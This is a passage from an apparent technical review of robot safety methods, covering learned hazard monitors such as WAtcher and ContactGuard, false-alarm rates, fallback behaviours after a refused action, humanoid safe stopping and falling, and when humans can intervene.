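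Engineers can calibrate on each kind of hazard separately. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) describes an established way to do this that gives a guarantee for every group, provided that the groups don't overlap. A filter has no advance information about which kind of hazard it is facing, so it would have to use the strictest threshold. Calibrating for a 2% miss rate would also require at least 49 recorded hazards of each kind.

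Calibrating separately for each group of hazards would make the filter on the planner's latent stricter, but that filter still couldn't tell where the block was. It would have to refuse many actions wherever a block might be in order to catch nearly all the block hazards. Someone also has to name the groups beforehand, so a kind of hazard nobody thought of gets no guarantee of its own. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) note in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for every individual case are impossible without assumptions about the data.

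### What the sensors never recorded

A second encoder can recover only information that the first one dropped from the sensor readings. If two scenes produce the same readings, every encoder gives them the same latent. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), which predicts a robot's chances of staying safe from camera images, excludes such cases and gives the example of an aircraft whose safety depends on stresses inside its structure that don't show up in images.

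An extra sensor can help, as it did with the rice, and so can a memory of earlier events, as with the wax. Otherwise, the filter has to assume the worst about whatever it can't measure. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) does this for moving obstacles hidden from a robot's sensors. It assumes that any hidden area may contain an obstacle whose speed has a known limit. If the limit is 1.6 m/s, a person behind a shelf could be up to 80 cm outside the hidden area half a second later. The filter treats the hidden area and the 80 cm around it as occupied, and keeps the robot in states from which it can still avoid a collision.

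The robot therefore has to be cautious at every blind corner, even though usually nobody is there. The guarantee also depends on the speed limit, so it would not cover a child who runs out at 3 m/s. And the method applies only to hazards that an engineer has thought to describe. A filter built to prevent collisions with people behind shelves would not detect that the coffee in an opaque mug is hot.

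## Can a robot reject an action by looking at its imagined outcome?

A world-action model predicts what the robot's cameras will show, so a check can look for an accident in that prediction before the robot moves. Latent safety filters evaluate one action at a time, while the checks described here mostly evaluate a whole action chunk, often about a second of movement, which the robot then carries out or rejects. Ruan and colleagues compared the predicted future with the real one, which reveals an error only after the robot has moved.

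### How WAtcher checks a chunk

In November 2026, Shan and colleagues published the best-documented check of this kind. Their system, WAtcher, pairs a small world-action model with a separate risk network called Safe-Guard. Suppose the robot has to carry a cup past a bottle:

1. The policy, which has about a billion parameters, proposes 16 commands, or roughly one second of movement.
2. The video component of the same model runs again with those 16 commands fixed. In two noise-removal steps, it predicts how the scene will look from each of three cameras at the end of the chunk. This takes 29 milliseconds.
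3. Safe-Guard, which has only 1.7 million parameters, receives the imagined pictures, the current camera images, the joint positions and all 16 commands. It gives each command a risk score between 0 and 1, and the chunk as a whole another. Decoding the pictures and scoring the chunk takes 3 milliseconds.
4. If the highest of the 17 scores reaches a threshold (0.40 in the main simulator), the robot backs away a little and the policy proposes a new chunk. Otherwise the robot carries out the commands.

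Because the highest score is used, one bad command is enough for a refusal. If 15 commands score 0.05 and one scores 0.60, the average is only 0.08, but the robot still refuses the chunk. The score for the whole chunk is meant to catch hazards that don't show up in any single command, such as a grip that loosens gradually.

The check lengthens each decision from 92 to 124 milliseconds on a workstation graphics processor. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels about 3 cm in the extra time.

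### Labels from recorded accidents

Robot demonstrations contain few accidents, so Shan and colleagues created their own, mostly in simulation. A program restored the robot to a saved moment in an expert's demonstration and altered the next chunk of actions. It might aim the gripper into the table, open the fingers slightly while they held an object, or steer a knife towards a person's hand. The program then ran the altered chunk and recorded what happened.

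These events made a chunk hazardous:

- The robot or something it held struck an object, the table or the robot itself, outside an intended grasp.
- An object fell more than 3 cm within half a second of leaving the gripper, outside a planned release.
- A joint came within 2° of its limit or exceeded its permitted speed.
- A knife touched a person's hand, or a sharp object came within 5 cm of a model animal.

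A chunk was not labeled hazardous just because of the alteration or a failure to complete the task. The program had to run every chunk because the same commands can be safe in one layout and dangerous in another. In a separate test, two fixed chunks were each run in 80 layouts, and 79 of the 160 runs caused contact.

The result was 25,434 labeled windows, each pairing a moment with a proposed chunk, and 7,392 of them were hazardous. Of the total, 360 came from LIBERO, 258 from a real arm, and the rest from the simulator RoboTwin. A person verified every label from the real arm. The rules left 6.8% of cases unclear. A language-model agent reviewed these, and the researchers discarded about a fifth of them because the agent couldn't settle them. Two people who labeled 300 random windows from video agreed with the automatic labels 95.7% of the time.

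In simulation, even an average force of 1.25 newtons over 4 milliseconds, about the weight of a small apple, counts as contact. Many of the "hazards" in the results are therefore light knocks, and the figures aren't injury rates.

### Fewer accidents in simulation and on a real arm

Shan and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hazards detected and the share of safe chunks accepted. On 1,352 windows not used for training or tuning, Safe-Guard averaged 92.1% over three training runs. The version they selected detected 567 of 613 hazards and refused 60 of 739 safe chunks. On four tasks absent from its training, balanced accuracy fell to 75.9%.

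They then let the simulated robot act on the verdicts, in 400 trials on familiar tasks and 400 on unfamiliar ones:

| Check | Familiar tasks: trials with a hazard | Task success | Unfamiliar tasks: trials with a hazard | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 78.5% | 29.8% | 71.5% |
| Safe-Guard without imagined pictures | 16.8% | 79.5% | 21.8% | 72.0% |
| Safe-Guard | 10.8% | 81.3% | 17.3% | 73.0% |

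A check that refuses more chunks will prevent more accidents even if it chooses them badly, so the researchers matched the refusal rates of the two versions at 7–8%. In a smaller test, they also refused chunks at random, as often as Safe-Guard did. Random refusals reduced hazardous trials from 27.5% to 25.0%, while Safe-Guard reduced them to 10.0%.

With an earlier version of Safe-Guard, 39 of 400 trials were still hazardous, and the researchers traced the cause of each. In 22, Safe-Guard had accepted the chunk that caused the accident. In another 12, an earlier chunk had set up the accident, for example by leaving an object where it later tipped over. Safe-Guard checks for hazards only during the chunk and for half a second after a release, whereas a latent filter's safety value is meant to cover anything that could happen afterward.

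Tests on a real UR7e arm covered three dangers in 20 layouts each: a bottle in the arm's path, a cup near the table's edge, and an approach deliberately aimed 3 cm too low. Compared with running the arm without a check, Safe-Guard reduced the number of runs that ended in a hazard from 43 of 60 to 6 and increased the number of completed tasks from 18 to 44. It also raised a false alarm in 3 of 60 layouts without the danger.

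This result required the 258 windows from the real arm. A version trained only in simulation left 25 hazards, and one trained only on the real windows left 23. On five ordinary tasks, the arm succeeded in 74.0% of trials with Safe-Guard and 75.5% without it, a difference of three trials in 200.

### What the imagined picture adds

Safe-Guard can detect many hazards without any imagined picture, because it also receives the current images and the commands. To measure what the pictures add, Shan and colleagues retrained it with different sources of the future and tested each version on validation data:

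| Future given to Safe-Guard | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.9% |
| Imagined while the policy was choosing its commands | 86.0% |
| Imagined by a separate world model | 87.6% |
| Imagined in a second run, with the commands fixed | 89.7% |
| Taken from the simulator itself | 93.6% |

The second run added 4.8 percentage points. The future the policy had already imagined added only 1.1, probably because it wasn't tied to the exact commands under review. Imagination helped most with slips and falls, where accuracy rose from 79.6% to 87.5%. It helped less with contacts, where accuracy rose from 88.4% to 91.0%, since the commanded positions alone often show that the arm will hit something.

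A gain of a few points in accuracy made a larger difference in practice. On the familiar tasks, Safe-Guard reduced the number of hazardous trials by 65. The version without imagined pictures reduced it by 41, so the pictures account for the other 24. On the real arm, 13 hazards remained without the pictures and 6 with them.

What information Safe-Guard uses from the imagined pictures is less clear. On the real arm, pictures of more than about 0.3 seconds ahead are blurry, but Safe-Guard uses one from about 1.07 seconds ahead. In simulation, greying out the robot in the imagined pictures reduced the 4.8-point gain by only 1.2 points, so most of the gain came from the rest of the scene.

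Shan and colleagues also compared Safe-Guard with ten general AI models on 300 questions about proposed chunks. Safe-Guard scored 94.2%, and the best general model, GPT-6.1-Sol, scored 73.0%. But the general models received only the current images and the commands written out as numbers, without the imagined pictures. When the researchers later gave three of them the pictures, their scores rose by 2.5 to 3 points. GPT-6-Astra reached 81.0% when it also received a drawing of the gripper's path, the labeling rules and some examples.

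Much of Safe-Guard's lead seems to come from training on similar tasks. On 200 windows from unfamiliar tasks, it scored 77.0%, compared with 74.4% for the fully briefed GPT-6-Astra. GPT-6-Astra detected 43 of the 57 hazards and Safe-Guard detected 36, but GPT-6-Astra also refused 27% of the safe chunks, compared with 9% for Safe-Guard. The general models typically took 21 to 48 seconds per answer, far too long to check a one-second chunk.

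### Monitors that use other signals

*ContactGuard* (Zheng, Johnson-Roberson and Zhi, 2026) checks for failure only just before a grasp. Its monitor waits until the policy's action chunk contains a command to close the gripper. Half a second before the gripper closes, a separate world model predicts the latent representation for half a second after it closes, and a simple classifier uses that prediction to estimate whether the grasp will fail. The calculation takes about 22 milliseconds. The world model learns from unlabeled recordings, so people need to label only about 250 grasps per task.

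In 200 live attempts to grasp a cup, a box, a pencil or a towel, ContactGuard flagged 82 of the 94 grasps that failed and 13 of the 106 that succeeded. After each alarm, the robot paused for five seconds with its gripper open, then finished the grasp so the researchers could see whether the alarm was right. The figures therefore measure how well ContactGuard predicted failed grasps, which aren't necessarily dangerous. The robot had no other way to complete the task.

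The prediction helped here too. A classifier using only the current latent ranked a random failed grasp as riskier than a random successful one 83–86% of the time, depending on the task. With the predicted latent, it did so 90–97% of the time.

A monitor can also choose between plans instead of refusing one. *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, which has the policy propose several plans and predicts the latents that would follow from each. A vision-language model, trained to interpret these latents, describes each outcome in words and picks the plan that best fits the instruction. If someone asks the robot to serve a guest a cup of water, FOREWARN can choose a plan that grasps the cup by the handle over one that puts a finger in the water. The researchers report an improvement of more than 30% over the unaided policy. However, the selection rule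 always returns one of the proposed plans, so it offers no protection when all of them are dangerous.

Other monitors work during the movement. *SAFE* (2025) detects failures from the internal activations of a vision-language-action model, without generating an imagined outcome. These activations tend to look alike when the robot is failing, even on different tasks. On simulated tasks absent from its training, the detector scored a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful one about 78% of the time. It needs little extra computation, but its warning can come late. In one illustrated run, the activations moved into the region associated with failure when the robot dropped a pot.

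In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) use a world model's uncertainty to detect failures. They trained the model only on normal runs of a two-armed robot plugging in data-centre cables, so its predictions should become less certain when something unusual happens. In one recorded failure, the uncertainty spiked shortly before the robot dropped the cable. It also rose during harmless grasp attempts, which were rare in the training data.

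Ward and colleagues' headline accuracy of 92.0% comes from only seven normal and nine failed runs, so a single run changes it by about six points. A technician controlled the robot from more than 7,000 miles away, and the team leaves autonomous policies for later work.

Shan and colleagues trained their own versions of two of these monitors on the WAtcher data. On the blind windows, Safe-Guard scored 92.1%, the ContactGuard-style monitor 87.9%, and the SAFE-style monitor 81.8%. The ContactGuard-style version differs from the original in several ways, so its score is only a rough guide to how the published system would perform.

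### Why most alarms are false

A check can be right 92% of the time and still raise mostly false alarms, because hazards are rare. Let $h$ be the share of chunks that are hazardous, $d$ the share of hazards that the check detects, and $f$ the share of safe chunks that it refuses. The share of alarms that are false is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,f}{(1-h)\,f + h\,d}$$

Suppose one chunk in 1,000 is hazardous and the check is 92% accurate on both hazardous and safe chunks. In 1,000 chunks, it detects the one hazard with probability 0.92 and refuses about 80 of the 999 safe chunks. On average, that is about 87 false alarms for every hazard detected.

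| Hazardous chunks per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 453 (as in the blind test) | 417 | 44 | 10% |
| 18 (as in the simulated trials) | 17 | 79 | 83% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 80 | 99% |

The middle row is close to what Shan and colleagues measured. In the 400 trials with the earlier version of Safe-Guard, the policy proposed 9,936 chunks, of which 178 were hazardous. Safe-Guard refused 146 of the hazardous chunks and 520 safe ones, so 78% of its refusals were false. In a smaller set of trials, each false refusal caused a retreat of about 1.4 seconds, which is tolerable for a robot stacking blocks.

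At one hazard per 1,000 chunks, the robot would refuse about one chunk in 12, and nearly all of those chunks would be safe. For half the alarms to be real, the check would have to refuse only about 0.09% of safe chunks instead of 8%. It would still miss 8% of the hazards, or one per 12,500 chunks. If each chunk lasts one second, that is one miss about every three and a half hours of continuous work.

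### Dangers that depend on meaning

A collision or a fall shows up in forces and heights, but some actions are dangerous only because of what the objects are. *EMBGUARD* (Choi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of watering a plant that stands above a power strip. Its guardrail, EMBGuard, takes a photograph and an action described in words. It reports whether the action is risky, which of seven kinds of risk it poses (such as fire, cuts or poisoning), and what in the scene causes the risk.

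The training data are 15,100 pairs of an AI-generated image and an action. Many scenes have variants that differ only in whether the action is dangerous. For example, a robot waters a plant above a power strip in one scene, while in the variants the power strip is absent or the robot moves it away instead of watering. This makes the model less likely to flag an action just because a power strip is present. Choi and colleagues report that, on 329 real photographs, models with 2 and 4 billion parameters performed about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models in 2025, and raised far fewer false alarms.

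ASIMOV, a benchmark from Google DeepMind, also tests whether AI models recognise dangers of this kind. Choi and colleagues note that the ASIMOV paper discusses guardrails as a concept but doesn't implement one. Neither a good ASIMOV score nor EMBGuard's approval would show that a movement is safe, because a description such as "water the plant" doesn't specify how fast the arm swings or where the spout points. A robot would also need a check on its motor commands.

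WAtcher's data include a few such dangers, but only 126 of its 7,392 hazardous windows involve a sharp object near a hand or an animal. In 21 of the 300 test questions, the robot makes the same cut with a knife, and only the position of a person's hand determines whether it is dangerous. Safe-Guard answered all 21 correctly. Seven of the ten general models flagged nearly every cut, safe or not, apparently reacting to the knife rather than the hand. Shan and colleagues rightly call this part of their work preliminary, since it includes only seven hazardous cases.

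### When the policy and the check make the same mistake

According to NVIDIA's *What Is a World Action Model?*, developers can inspect predicted frames to find out whether a failure came from the world model or from the part that produces the actions. Most of DreamZero's failures were already visible in its predicted videos, which supports this. But the same page describes a system that derives its commands "without ever generating full images", so developers would have to add a decoding step to get pictures they could inspect. Even when developers can diagnose a failure afterward, an automatic check might not have prevented it.

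The main objection to such a check is that it can miss the same hazards as the policy, because both rely on the same video component. If that component wrongly predicts a firm grip, the policy may propose the lift and Safe-Guard may receive a prediction that makes the lift look safe. Wang and colleagues call this a common-mode failure, in which one fault affects several parts of a system at once. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that a hazard their video component can't predict "may be both proposed and accepted". Researchers have also shown that an attacker can make a model's actions diverge from its imagined future.

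It is unclear how much shared blind spots matter in practice. An early version of Safe-Guard detected 84% of the hazards that the researchers created by altering demonstrations, but only 74% of those in the policy's own proposals. Shared blind spots would produce such a drop, but the detection rate of the ContactGuard-style monitor, which has its own predictor, also fell, from 73% to 66%. The policy's own hazards may be harder to detect. The test included only 96 of them, so the difference between the two drops amounts to about three hazards.

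Using a separate world model lowered Safe-Guard's accuracy from 89.7% to 87.6%. This is weak evidence against using an independent model, because the separate model started as a copy of the same video component and was trained on many of the same recordings, so it probably made many of the same errors.

A more independent check would calculate collisions from the shapes and positions of objects. Shan and colleagues tested one in simulation, where the exact geometry was available. At the same refusal rate as Safe-Guard, it left slightly fewer trials with a contact (11 compared with 14) but almost twice as many with a slip or fall (49 compared with 25). Running both checks together left 36 hazardous trials out of 400, compared with 39 for Safe-Guard alone. On a real robot, the geometric check would have to estimate the shapes from camera images, which would introduce errors.

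## What should the robot do once an action is refused?

Refusing an action protects people only if the robot can do something safe instead. An arm swinging a full mug across a table keeps moving after its filter rejects the next command, and it still holds the mug once it stops. Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* that a household robot must stay safe even when it can't finish its task, which they call "safe non-completion". Here, the robot could put the mug down away from people, but the filter has to intervene while that is still possible.

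### States from which the fallback still works

Mootz and colleagues define the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the fallback avoids failure and ends somewhere the robot can safely stay:

$$\mathcal C = \{x_0 :\ x_0,\dots,x_H \notin \mathcal F \ \text{ and } \ x_H \in \mathcal T\}, \qquad x_{i+1} = f(x_i, \pi_b(x_i))$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the fallback, $f$ gives the robot's true motion, $H$ is a number of steps and $\mathcal F$ is the failure set. The set $\mathcal T$ contains safe resting states, such as an arm standing still, and the robot never leaves this set while it follows the fallback.

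A robot that starts inside $\mathcal C$ stays inside if its filter works as follows:

1. The task policy proposes an action, and the filter works out the state that would follow.
2. If that state is in $\mathcal C$, the robot carries out the action and is still in the set.
3. If it isn't, the robot takes one step of the fallback. From the old state, the fallback had a route to $\mathcal T$ without a failure. The robot is now one step along that route, and the rest of it is still free of failures, so the new state is in $\mathcal C$ too.
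4. The same reasoning applies at the next step, and at every step after that.

The proof requires that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and that the filter never wrongly accepts an action. Mootz and colleagues allow for mistakes by calibrating the filter. If the filter wrongly accepts 2% of the actions that lead out of $\mathcal C$, and these errors are independent, a task policy that proposes 35 such actions has about a 50% chance of getting at least one accepted.

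Timing matters as much as accuracy. The hand in the earlier braking example moves at 1 m/s, brakes at 2.5 m/s² and needs 20 cm to stop. Suppose it is approaching a wall and its filter checks it every 0.1 seconds, or every 10 cm. At 35 cm from the wall, the filter can let it continue, because 25 cm will remain at the next check. At 25 cm it must refuse, because only 15 cm would remain. If the hand brakes immediately, it stops 5 cm short of the wall. If the filter refuses one check later, the hand brakes just as hard but hits the wall at

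$$\sqrt{1^2 - 2 \times 2.5 \times 0.15} = 0.5 \text{ m/s}$$

A filter that checked only the current state would make this mistake, because the hand can still stop at 25 cm. The filter has to test the state the proposed action would lead to. A camera image that is 0.1 seconds old can cause the same collision.

### Choosing a fallback

No single fallback suits every situation:

| Fallback | Suits | Can do harm when |
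|---|---|---|
| Freeze in the current position | A slow arm with a light, stable load | The arm is pressing on someone |
| Brake at a controlled rate | A moving robot with clear space ahead | A full container spills |
| Retreat along the path just taken | An arm about to knock something over | Someone has moved in behind it |
| Follow a learned recovery policy | A load that is starting to slip or tip | The situation is unlike the training data |
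| Set the load down | An interrupted delivery | No stable surface is within reach |
| Fall in a controlled way | A legged robot that can't regain its balance | Someone is standing close by |

The right way to brake depends on what the robot is carrying. Tsai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a Franka arm carried water. When the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, without accounting for the liquid, the water tilted by 22.3° and spilled. A stop that did account for the liquid took 0.87 seconds and tilted the water by 5.3°. If the arm slowed steadily from 1 m/s in both cases, the gentler stop would need about 7 cm more room. A full mug therefore shrinks the recoverable set, so a filter tuned with an empty mug would refuse unsafe actions too late.

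A learned recovery policy can respond to a slip in ways that are hard to program by hand. But if the policy was trained inside the world model, as in latent safety filters, the model's errors can make the recovery unsafe too.

WAtcher checks each action chunk against an imagined outcome. After a refusal, the simulated robot leaves its gripper as it is and moves back towards where it began the last accepted chunk. Shan and colleagues limit this retreat to 16 commands of at most 0.02 radians each, so no joint turns more than about 18°. Three refusals in a row trigger a protective stop.

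The arm retreats along the path it has just taken, which is probably clear, and keeps the gripper closed to avoid dropping whatever is in it. In 160 simulated trials, no retreat caused a hazard, and the protective stop was necessary in three. In a larger run of 400 trials, two hazards began during a retreat or a protective stop. These trials involved blocks and mugs, so they don't show how safe the retreat would be with a child standing behind the arm.

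### Stopping and falling on two legs

A walking humanoid falls over without power. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* calls this problem the "fail-passive gap". Stopping too hard can also make the robot fall. If the stop signal arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step first. In 12 tests, the researchers interrupted the link to a Unitree G1 or stopped the safety computer, and each time the robot came to a balanced stand in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds.

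A stop is less certain to succeed at higher speeds. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) proposes training a monitor to predict whether the fallback can still bring the robot to a safe state. Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, use two predictors. One estimates the probability of a successful stop, and the other estimates a safety value based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. The robot tries to stop only if both have been favourable for the last five readings (about a tenth of a second). Otherwise it switches to damping, in which the joints resist movement but no longer hold a pose, and the robot sinks to the ground.

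In simulation, the G1 stopped successfully from 96.4% of about 180,000 starting states taken from recordings of human movement. The success rate was over 94% at speeds below 2 m/s and declined at higher speeds. Long and colleagues also triggered stops near the most dangerous moment in each of 59 simulated motions. Stops failed in 9 of 510 trials on the easier motions, but in all 30 trials on the three hardest. On a real G1, stops failed in 28 of 30 attempts on the hardest of five motions. The researchers had not recorded the robot's pose, so they inferred these failures from the predictors' own readings.

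The predictors also make mistakes. On states like those in training, they approved 31 of the 797 stops that would have failed. On the human movements, requiring both predictors to agree still let through 18.5% of the failures. Sometimes the robot would do better to continue briefly, because its next step may bring it back to a state from which it can stop. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't consider this option.

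Once a fall is unavoidable, going limp is a poor choice. *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) tested several ways to fall, and a robot with no motor torque had the highest accelerations and joint forces. *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a G1 to fall with less damage. A small network predicts the fall about 0.4 seconds before impact, and a separate policy then takes over, typically pulling in the legs to lower the pelvis and using the arms to protect the head.

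The measured benefit depends on the comparison:

| Measure | Compared with | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Peak contact force, simulated | Continuing to walk | 68% |
| Peak contact force, simulated | Damping | 59% |
| Peak impulse, simulated | Damping | 18% |
| Peak impulse, real G1 | Damping | 22% |

The real robot did about as well as the simulation on the one measure available for both, but the improvement was much smaller than the headline 68%. The method works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground. *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) combines trained falls with padding, so that the robot's padded parts hit the ground first.

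Both systems mainly protect the robot. SafeFall's training penalises damage to the robot's head, hands and joints but has no penalty for hitting a bystander, though an arm stretched out to break a fall could hit one. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) sorts 126 recorded events in human–humanoid collaboration into 12 types. Falls onto a person were the most common, with 18 events, while 11 involved dropped objects and 6 involved stopping or restarting. A fall policy for a home would need to take people's positions as input and steer the body away from them.

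### The minimal risk condition of self-driving cars

For self-driving cars, the standard term for the state in which a fallback should end is "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip can't continue. The car reaches it by a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder.

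Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, point out that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky one in the circumstances and may not be safe. Stopping in a motorway lane keeps a car from driving into anything, but other cars can still hit it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that stopping without analysing the surroundings doesn't even count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

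*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused trouble. In Austin in 2026, a self-driving car stopped in the road near a fatal shooting and blocked an ambulance until emergency workers moved the car. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the narrow streets of North Beach and blocked traffic. In another case, a car stopped suddenly with a pedestrian pinned under a tyre. A robot arm that freezes while pressing someone's hand against a table would do similar harm.

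The collection contains only stops that went wrong, so it can't show how often stopping is the better choice. Official reports may not show it either. SAE's *ADS* (2026), which the engineering association submitted to a UN working group in April, pointed out that the draft rules didn't require companies to report a car that had stopped in an unsafe place. The UN regulation on automated driving, number 185, passed in June, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

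### Starting again

After a fallback, the task policy may stall, as happened repeatedly with UNISafe, or propose the same dangerous action again. Demonstrations usually don't include a filter pulling the arm back halfway through a task, so they don't teach the policy how to resume.

Shan and colleagues saw such repetition with WAtcher. The 178 hazardous chunks in their 400 trials came from only 105 trials, partly because the policy often proposed a similar chunk after a retreat. Each repetition gives the check another chance to make a mistake. If a hazardous chunk had an independent 18% chance of acceptance each time, close to the average miss rate, the chance that at least one of three attempts would get through would be

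$$1 - 0.82^3 \approx 45\%$$

The real figure is probably lower, because similar chunks should receive similar scores. Still, this is a good reason to stop after a few refusals instead of retrying indefinitely.

Engineers can also train the task policy to resume the task after a fallback. Shan and colleagues cite RACER, which learns to recover from failures by training on deliberately disturbed demonstrations. Such training would have to include the positions where the fallback leaves the robot.

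Under EU rules, a car may restart only after its own checks or a human operator confirm that the cause of the stop has gone. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 possible causes, from a software error to flash ice, and note that the rules contain little guidance on how to resume safely after any of them. A robot could follow the same principle by retrying a refused action only if something relevant has changed, such as a person moving out of the way.

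The objects may have changed too. In the humanoid work cell described above, an interruption while the robot is handling a part may leave the part in an unknown position. Gao and colleagues similarly note that a robot that falls has to do more than get back up. If it was carrying a cup, it also has to find the cup and check the floor for broken glass.

### When refusing costs more than acting

Even if an unfinished task costs less than an accident, as Cao and Bansal argue, not every extra refusal is worthwhile. Shan and colleagues varied WAtcher's threshold in their 160 trials:

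| Threshold | Trials with a hazard | Retreat time per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 12.5% | 1.0 s |
| 0.40 | 8.1% | 1.8 s |
| 0.30 | 5.6% | 3.2 s |

Lowering the threshold from 0.60 to 0.40 prevented seven hazardous trials and added about 18 seconds of retreating for each one prevented. Lowering it further to 0.30 prevented another four, with about 56 seconds of extra retreating for each. Many of these hazards were light knocks, and a minute of retreating may be too long to prevent one, but it would be well worth it when a knife is near someone's hand.

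This comparison assumes that waiting is harmless, which isn't always true. In the hot-wax experiment described earlier, the robot had to lift the pan to prevent overheating, so staying still would have caused the failure. A robot that has turned on a bath tap also can't abandon the task.

The hardest case may be a robot lifting a patient from a bed to a chair. If its grip begins to slip halfway, releasing the patient causes the injury the filter is supposed to prevent, and freezing keeps the patient in the air while the grip gets worse. The robot has to lower the patient onto the nearest support, which could mean completing the movement the filter has just refused.

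Tsai and colleagues conclude that a robot must have a safe way to continue or stop at every point in a task, which they call "protection viability". They suggest faster control, a separate layer for quick reactions, and earlier prediction of hazards. They also propose that tests record whether a safe recovery remained possible, even when no accident occurred. Their position paper reports no new experiments, and the requirement would be difficult to check in a home, where loads and surroundings keep changing. Still, it means that before lifting the patient, the robot should check that it could lower them safely from every point along the way. If it can't, it should refuse while they are still in bed and waiting for a nurse would only cause a delay.

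## When can a human step in soon enough?

A nurse who gets a call before the robot lifts a patient can take a few minutes to arrive. If the call comes when the patient is already in the air, a few minutes is far too long. The ways of involving a person differ mainly in who notices the problem and how long the robot can wait:

| Arrangement | Who starts it | Time the person has |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before a task | The robot, as a fixed step | As long as they want |
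| Request for help | The robot, when it is unsure | As long as the robot can safely wait |
| Remote operation of a hard chore | The owner, by appointment | None to spare, since the operator directs each movement |
| Supervision | Someone watching the robot | Usually a few seconds at most |
| Stop button | Anyone nearby | Often less than a second |

Having a person approve the robot's plan is the easiest form of intervention to arrange, but it doesn't cover the movements that carry out the plan. A nurse could sensibly approve "take the coffee to the resident by the window", and the gripper could still close on the rim of the mug.

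### Asking before acting

A robot that asks about everything is no use, and one that relies on its own confidence may ask too seldom. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, proposed a way to set the level in between. Their system, KnowNo, works with a language model that plans a robot's next step in words. Suppose someone says "place the bowl in the microwave" and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The language model writes down four possible next steps, KnowNo adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each option $y$ a confidence $\hat f(y)$. KnowNo then keeps every option that passes a threshold:

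$$C = \{\,y : \hat f(y) \ge 1-\hat q\,\}$$

If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person to choose. For example, if the threshold is 0.25 and the confidences (invented here) are 0.50 for the plastic bowl and 0.35 for the metal one, both options remain and the robot asks. If the person had said "the plastic bowl", the confidence for that bowl might be 0.90, and the robot would go ahead.

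KnowNo sets the threshold by conformal calibration on 400 example scenes for which people had marked the right answer. The threshold is low enough that the right answer would stay in the set about as often as the user requires, say 85% of the time. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence the right answer received at any step, so the success rate applies to the whole task.

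Ren and colleagues tried this on two real robots. An arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's tastes, and a mobile robot moved and threw away things in an office kitchen:

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Steps with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% |
| Sorting food, no help | – | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% |
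| Kitchen, no help | – | 62% | 51% | 0% |

KnowNo's plans met their target success rates. A simpler rule, which adds options until their combined confidence is high enough, planned equally well but asked questions at a larger share of the steps, by 14 percentage points. KnowNo still asked at least one question in 92% of the sorting trials. Its guarantee also doesn't cover how the arm carries out the plan, and in the kitchen the robot failed at about one in ten of the tasks for which it had the right plan.

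The guarantee applies to success rather than safety. A target of 85% allows 15% of plans to be wrong, and the calculation treats putting a can in the wrong bin the same as putting a metal bowl in the microwave. The guarantee also assumes that people answer correctly. If they picked the wrong option in one answer out of ten, the share of right plans in the kitchen could fall from 87% to about 80%.

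KnowNo can only ask about things that appear in its written description of the scene. More recently, Tsai and colleagues considered a case where that description may be incomplete. A robot has to move a desk lamp whose cord may be looped through the handle of a glass pitcher. If the robot can't see where the cord runs, they argue, it should look from another side or ask the owner before moving the lamp. A planner that had not detected the cord would be confident and wouldn't ask. They apply the same rule to a robot's memory. If someone interrupts the robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth, it should inspect the cloth again or get confirmation before wiping a white chair with it, even if its log lists the cloth as "cleaned". These are thought experiments, and the hard part is getting the robot to recognise that it is missing something.

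### Learning from the moments when people step in

Robots can also learn from interventions. In HG-DAgger (2019), a person watches the robot practise and takes the controls when it seems about to go wrong. The robot then trains on what the person did. In ThriftyDAgger (2021), the robot decides when to ask for a takeover. It asks when the situation looks unfamiliar or success looks unlikely, within a limit on how often it may interrupt. Both methods need someone who can operate the robot well.

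Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, ask for much less. A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one when it starts to look unsafe. The method saves the state at which each stopped run ended, and compares any new state $x$ with these unsafe states $x_i$ and with states $y_j$ from safe runs:

$$s(x) = \min_i d(x, x_i) - \min_j d(x, y_j)$$

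where $d$ is a measure of difference. A low score means that the robot is closer to a remembered danger than to anything safe, and the system raises an alarm when the score is at or below a threshold $r$.

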